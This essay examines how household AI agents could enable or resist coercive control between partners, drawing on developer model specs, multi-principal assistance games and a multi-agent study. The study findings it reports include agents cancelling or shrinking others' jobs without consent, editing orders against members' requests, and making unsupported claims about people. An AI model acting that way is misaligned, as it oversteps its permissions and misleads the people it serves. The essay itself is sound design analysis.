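An AI agent has little information for judging what one partner says about the other. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves or their intentions. Alex might tell an agent that Bea, Alex's partner, is ill and should not be alone for long. In many homes a partner who says this is telling the truth. But the agent can't check whether Bea is ill, whether she agreed to the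 arrangement, or whether she and Alex are still together.

Askell and colleagues suggest handling such uncertainty by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. If 1,000 people ask whether their partner is home yet, most of them probably have an ordinary reason, such as planning dinner. The agent should answer, because refusing them all would be unreasonable and an answer gives the few abusers among them only a little help.

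This reasoning works less well for coercive control, because an agent that judges one message at a time will miss the pattern. An agent with a memory could notice that Alex asks the question thirty times a day, which no lock could do. But it would have to keep and analyse a record of how the couple treat each other, so, like a speaker that listens for violence, it would protect Bea by monitoring her home more closely.

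Agents also do things nobody asked for. Askell and colleagues hold uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, which is a sensible rule for an agent that is always on. If the agent tells Alex, without being asked, that Bea came in at two in the morning, it has started to monitor her.

An agent can also obscure who gave an order. Suppose the heating goes off at three in the morning and the log shows only that the agent turned it off. Alex may have ordered it, or may have told the agent months ago to save money and then forgotten. Victim-survivors already struggle to prove who changed a thermostat, and with an agent involved, the person responsible has a better excuse. A developer could partly solve this by recording whose instruction led to each action. Each resident would need to see the actions that affected them but not other residents' requests, or Alex could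 also use the record to check on Bea.

### One principal, with rules to protect outsiders

The leading developers mostly have agents serve their principals and limit what the agents may do to other people. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

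OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values as well as instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and that another, harm minimization, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Both could protect Bea. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the user directs the model's work within limits that OpenAI and app developers set. If the account is Alex's, the model is therefore meant to be faithful mainly to Alex's intent.

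There are good reasons to design agents to serve their owners within rules that protect everyone else. People already accept this arrangement with lawyers and builders, and it is usually clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The rules can also cover people who will never have an account, such as the neighbour across the street. An agent that overrode its owner whenever it thought others would benefit would be unpredictable and hard to correct. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue that goal on their own.

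The main objection is that the agent considers Bea's interests without giving her a say. It has to guess what they are, largely from what Alex tells it, and she can't correct the guess. Her protection may also depend on how she reaches the agent, because Askell and colleagues define a user by the person's role in the conversation. If Bea speaks to a Claude-based agent in the kitchen, she may count as a user, and Claude should then never help with clearly illegal privacy violations against her, even if the company that built the product tells it to. If she emails Alex and the agent reads the message, she is an outsider. Claude should still care about her wellbeing, but treat any request in her email as information, not as an instruction.

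The rules also leave difficult cases to Claude's judgement. Anthropic lists seven things that Claude must never do under any instructions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. None of them concerns control of a partner, so Claude has to weigh Bea's privacy against Alex's wishes each time. This is understandable, since a flat ban would also block many harmless questions. Askell and colleagues add that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the companies that build on Claude can have their own safeguards. This is reassuring for a bank's chatbot, but the company behind the product in Alex and Bea's flat may never learn that Bea exists.

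Examples could make the rules clearer, but only if developers choose hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A useful example for a household would be a request that is caring in one home and controlling in another, even though the wording is the same.

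Developers also restrict their customers directly. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules that have been in force since 12 November. They include new examples based on misuse of Claude for surveillance and new controls on physical actions that Claude takes autonomously, which would presumably include unlocking a door. The policy matters only if Anthropic finds out about a violation, and it is much less likely to detect one controlling partner than a company running thousands of fake accounts.

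### Several principals

Bea would have a say if the agent worked for her too. An assistance game is a mathematical model of an agent that acts for a person but has to learn what that person wants, for instance from the person's choices. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger and others, 2020), which Yang and colleagues cite for the idea of an agent with several principals, extends the model to groups. In the version it analyses most closely, each person first makes choices that reveal their preferences, and the agent then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs.

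Drawing on results from voting theory, they pointed out that people may gain by misleading such an agent. In the earlier thermostat example, with equal weights, the agent chose 20 °C. Suppose Alex, whose true scores for 18, 20 and 22 °C were 10, 7 and 2, claims 10, 3 and 0 instead:

| Temperature | Alex's claimed score | Bea's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 °C | 3 | 7 | 10 |
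| 22 °C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent now chooses 18 °C. Alex gains 3 points by exaggerating, and Bea loses 6. Fickinger and others explored a natural check on this: people who make misleading choices have to live with the results while the agent is learning. The check works if Alex has to sit in an uncomfortable room to keep up the pretence, but it has no effect here because Alex really likes 18 °C best.

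Fear is a worse problem than exaggeration for an agent that learns from people's choices. If Bea keeps the heating at 18 °C whenever Alex is home because she dreads an argument, the agent will infer that she prefers that temperature. As Alex's control over her increases, she will seem more content to the agent.

The agent could instead ask Bea in private. In tests by Yang and colleagues, each user had a private session with the agent and received only the results of their own requests. But a private session protects Bea only if Alex can't open it. Someone also has to decide who counts as a principal and how much weight each one gets, which again raises the question of who can change the rules. For a couple who get along, equal weights and private sessions would still be clearly better than an agent that works only for Alex. They wouldn't help the cleaner unless the household made her a principal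 too.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Bea could also get her own agent and let it deal with Alex's. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. They created 77 scenarios in four settings where people shared something that could not satisfy them all, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5.

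| Setting | What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Limited testing time before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
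| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | One person's particular request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The reasons for failure differed. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an agent can evidently improve the group's result by acting against one of its members. That is a reason to worry about judging a household agent by the household's average satisfaction.

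The personal assistant scenarios are the closest to home life. In these, one member of a group might want only a side dish, or need to eat early because of medication. Across the four models tested, the request reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, but that agent could see the message in time in only 47% to 67%. When it could, it honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it could not. In most team runs, an agent also edited the order in a way that went against the request. Claude agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of their runs, which is alarming if the claim is that the person has agreed to something.

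Separate agents could have done better. When the researchers reran failed team runs and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking and following up information raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. The results support good rules for shared resources at least as much as they support using a single agent.

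The simulations also leave out most of what matters in an abusive home. The researchers used language models to help write the scenarios, and no real person had to live with the results. The simulated people made competing requests that left room for useful compromises, and none of them wanted to hurt or frighten anyone else. Nobody owned the coordinator, whereas a household agent would be tied to someone's account. The main scores measured group results and whether requests were preserved, but not whether private information stayed private. If Bea had contacted an advocate, two agents that coordinated dinner badly would be much safer for her than one efficient agent that knew about the call and was under Alex's control. Language models also judged which interference lacked consent and which claims lacked support, and the researchers did not check these judgements against human ones.

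### The account holder as a possible adversary

Abuse researchers start from the possibility that the account holder is the danger. They don't have to suspect Alex in particular, just as a company can require two signatures on a large cheque without accusing its treasurer of theft.

A designer who applied this to a home agent might have it decline, by default, to give regular reports on another adult's movements. The agent could announce when it starts using a camera for a new purpose, and anyone in the room could pause it. It would refuse to lock a resident out of the home, whoever asked. These limits apply in every household, so the agent doesn't have to identify abusive relationships or collect extra data to do so. They also address harm from features used as intended.

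Such limits would inconvenience many considerate people. Someone who looks after a partner with dementia may need regular reports on where that partner is. An exception for carers would help, but a controlling partner could claim it too, and the agent can't verify either person's account. Considerate owners might also switch to a rival agent with fewer restrictions.

The more serious objection is that the victim-survivor may be the account holder. Suppose the account belongs to Bea and she asks the agent to save video of Alex threatening her. If the agent announced each new use of a camera, Alex would learn what she was doing. If everyone in the home had a pause button, Alex could stop the recording. Rules that favour whoever lacks the account would help Alex here, and the agent cannot tell from the account whether its holder is the abuser or the victim-survivor.

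The adversarial view is therefore more useful for testing a design than for deciding whose side an agent should take. A developer could test each proposed rule with the abuser as the account holder, then with the victim-survivor, and keep the rules that do little damage in either case. A rule against locking residents out would probably pass, unless a court has ordered one of them to leave. A rule that everyone must be notified about every camera would probably fail.

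Warnings would be especially hard to get right. If an agent on Alex's account detected a pattern of control, it might warn Bea, who very likely knows already and may be waiting for a safe day to leave. Alex could then find the warning in the agent's history and learn that Bea had been told. Consultants at technology clinics avoid this by meeting the client away from the abuser and letting her decide what to do next. The agent has no comparably private place to talk to Bea, because Alex can question it at any time.
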